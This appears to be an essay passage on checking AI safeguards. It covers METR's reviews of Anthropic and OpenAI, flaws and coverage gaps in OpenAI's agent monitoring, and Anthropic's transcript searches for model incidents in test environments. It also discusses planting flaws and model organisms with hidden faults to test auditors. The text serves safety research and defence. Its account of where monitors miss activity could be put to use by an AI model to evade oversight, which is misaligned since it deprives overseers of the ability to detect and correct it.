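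Giving reviewers more access helps, but it makes their conclusions harder for others to check. METR saw extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment for the parts that matter most.

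Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a pilot exercise in which METR found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring software. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR has not evaluated that claim. The researchers also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. Even a perfect monitor would miss problems in the rest, just as a fuzzer misses bugs in code it never runs.

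### Searching before release

A company could learn more about a safeguard by running an automated search as well as a review before relying on it. For the software parts, the search can include fuzzing, using language models to read the code, and automatically checking that each setting does what its owner believes. For trained behaviour, it can involve generating very many situations and using other models to judge the responses. Those models serve as the oracle, so their mistakes limit what the search can find.

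Anthropic's investigation of its test incidents shows that a search can miss incidents by leaving out some of the records. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Preparing for outside review thus helped expose the gap before any outsider had read the transcripts.

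Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but it is limited evidence that the search would find others. If the search had an independent 50% chance of catching each incident, it would still find all four one time in sixteen. The four also came from tests built by the same company, so they may have resembled one another more than they resembled any undiscovered incident.

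### Testing reviewers with planted flaws

A better way to measure what a search or a reviewer misses is to plant flaws and count how many are found. The people being tested should not know which flaws are planted, and somebody has to remove them before the safeguard goes into use. The test also needs samples without flaws, because otherwise a reviewer who reports everything would get a perfect score.

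Suppose a company plants 60 flaws in a copy of its monitoring software. If reviewers find all 60, the company can use the rule of three to estimate that their miss rate for flaws of that kind is below about 5%. If they find 39, or 65%, and also report six real flaws, the company can estimate that the software had about nine real flaws (6/0.65) and that three are still undiscovered.

That estimate depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble the real ones. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, 65% of reviewers found a textbook flaw but only 21% found a missing check. If the company had planted textbook flaws while its real flaws were mostly missing checks, six discoveries would imply about 29 real flaws (6/0.21), with 23 still undiscovered. The company should therefore base some planted flaws on past failures that reviewers missed, and report a separate detection rate for each kind.

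Some tests already work this way. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers played a misbehaving AI to test Anthropic's monitors. For trained behaviour, researchers can deliberately give a model a hidden fault, creating what is called a model organism, and see whether auditors find it. METR considered trials with model organisms as part of the evidence in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It remains uncertain whether a planted fault is as hard to find as one that arises by accident.

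### Limiting the harm when a check fails

Even a well-measured review will miss some flaws, so a good design limits the damage each one can do. Florian Weimer's Bash patch did this by keeping strangers' text away from a parser that nobody could prove safe. In Yudkowsky's example, storing only a one-way scrambled form of each password is better than encrypting the password file, because a thief who reads the file still doesn't have the passwords. A programmer who encrypts the file could hide the key, then hide the key to that key, and so on up to seven keys, but the extra layers would add little because someone who finds a way to read the whole disk would probably get all seven.

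He still wants fallback defences, provided they don't make the system harder to understand. But he relies mainly on a defence that needs few assumptions, and he recommends writing those assumptions down as plain facts. "Nobody can guess the password" is too vague to check. The MIRI dialogue replaces it with two statements: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, or about 10¹⁵ equally likely possibilities, and no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. If both are true, the chance of a correct guess is at most about one in a thousand.

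The limit on guesses depends on three smaller assumptions. The system allows one attempt a second on each connection, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections. Multiplying these gives about 780 billion guesses, which is under the limit. A reviewer can check each number separately, and an automated test can confirm the rate of attempts every day.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests relied on the test machines having no internet connection, which nobody had checked well enough. A safer design would have each machine try to reach an outside address and would not start the test if the connection succeeded. It would also give the machine no passwords or permissions that mattered elsewhere, in case that check failed too.

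Yudkowsky suggests allowing AI systems that gain new abilities to take only actions an operator has approved, instead of expecting the operator to notice and stop bad ones. If nobody is paying attention, the system waits. This removes the need to react quickly, but it slows the work and relies on people to judge each request. An operator who has to approve hundreds of actions a day may start approving them without reading, so the approvals need planted tests as well.
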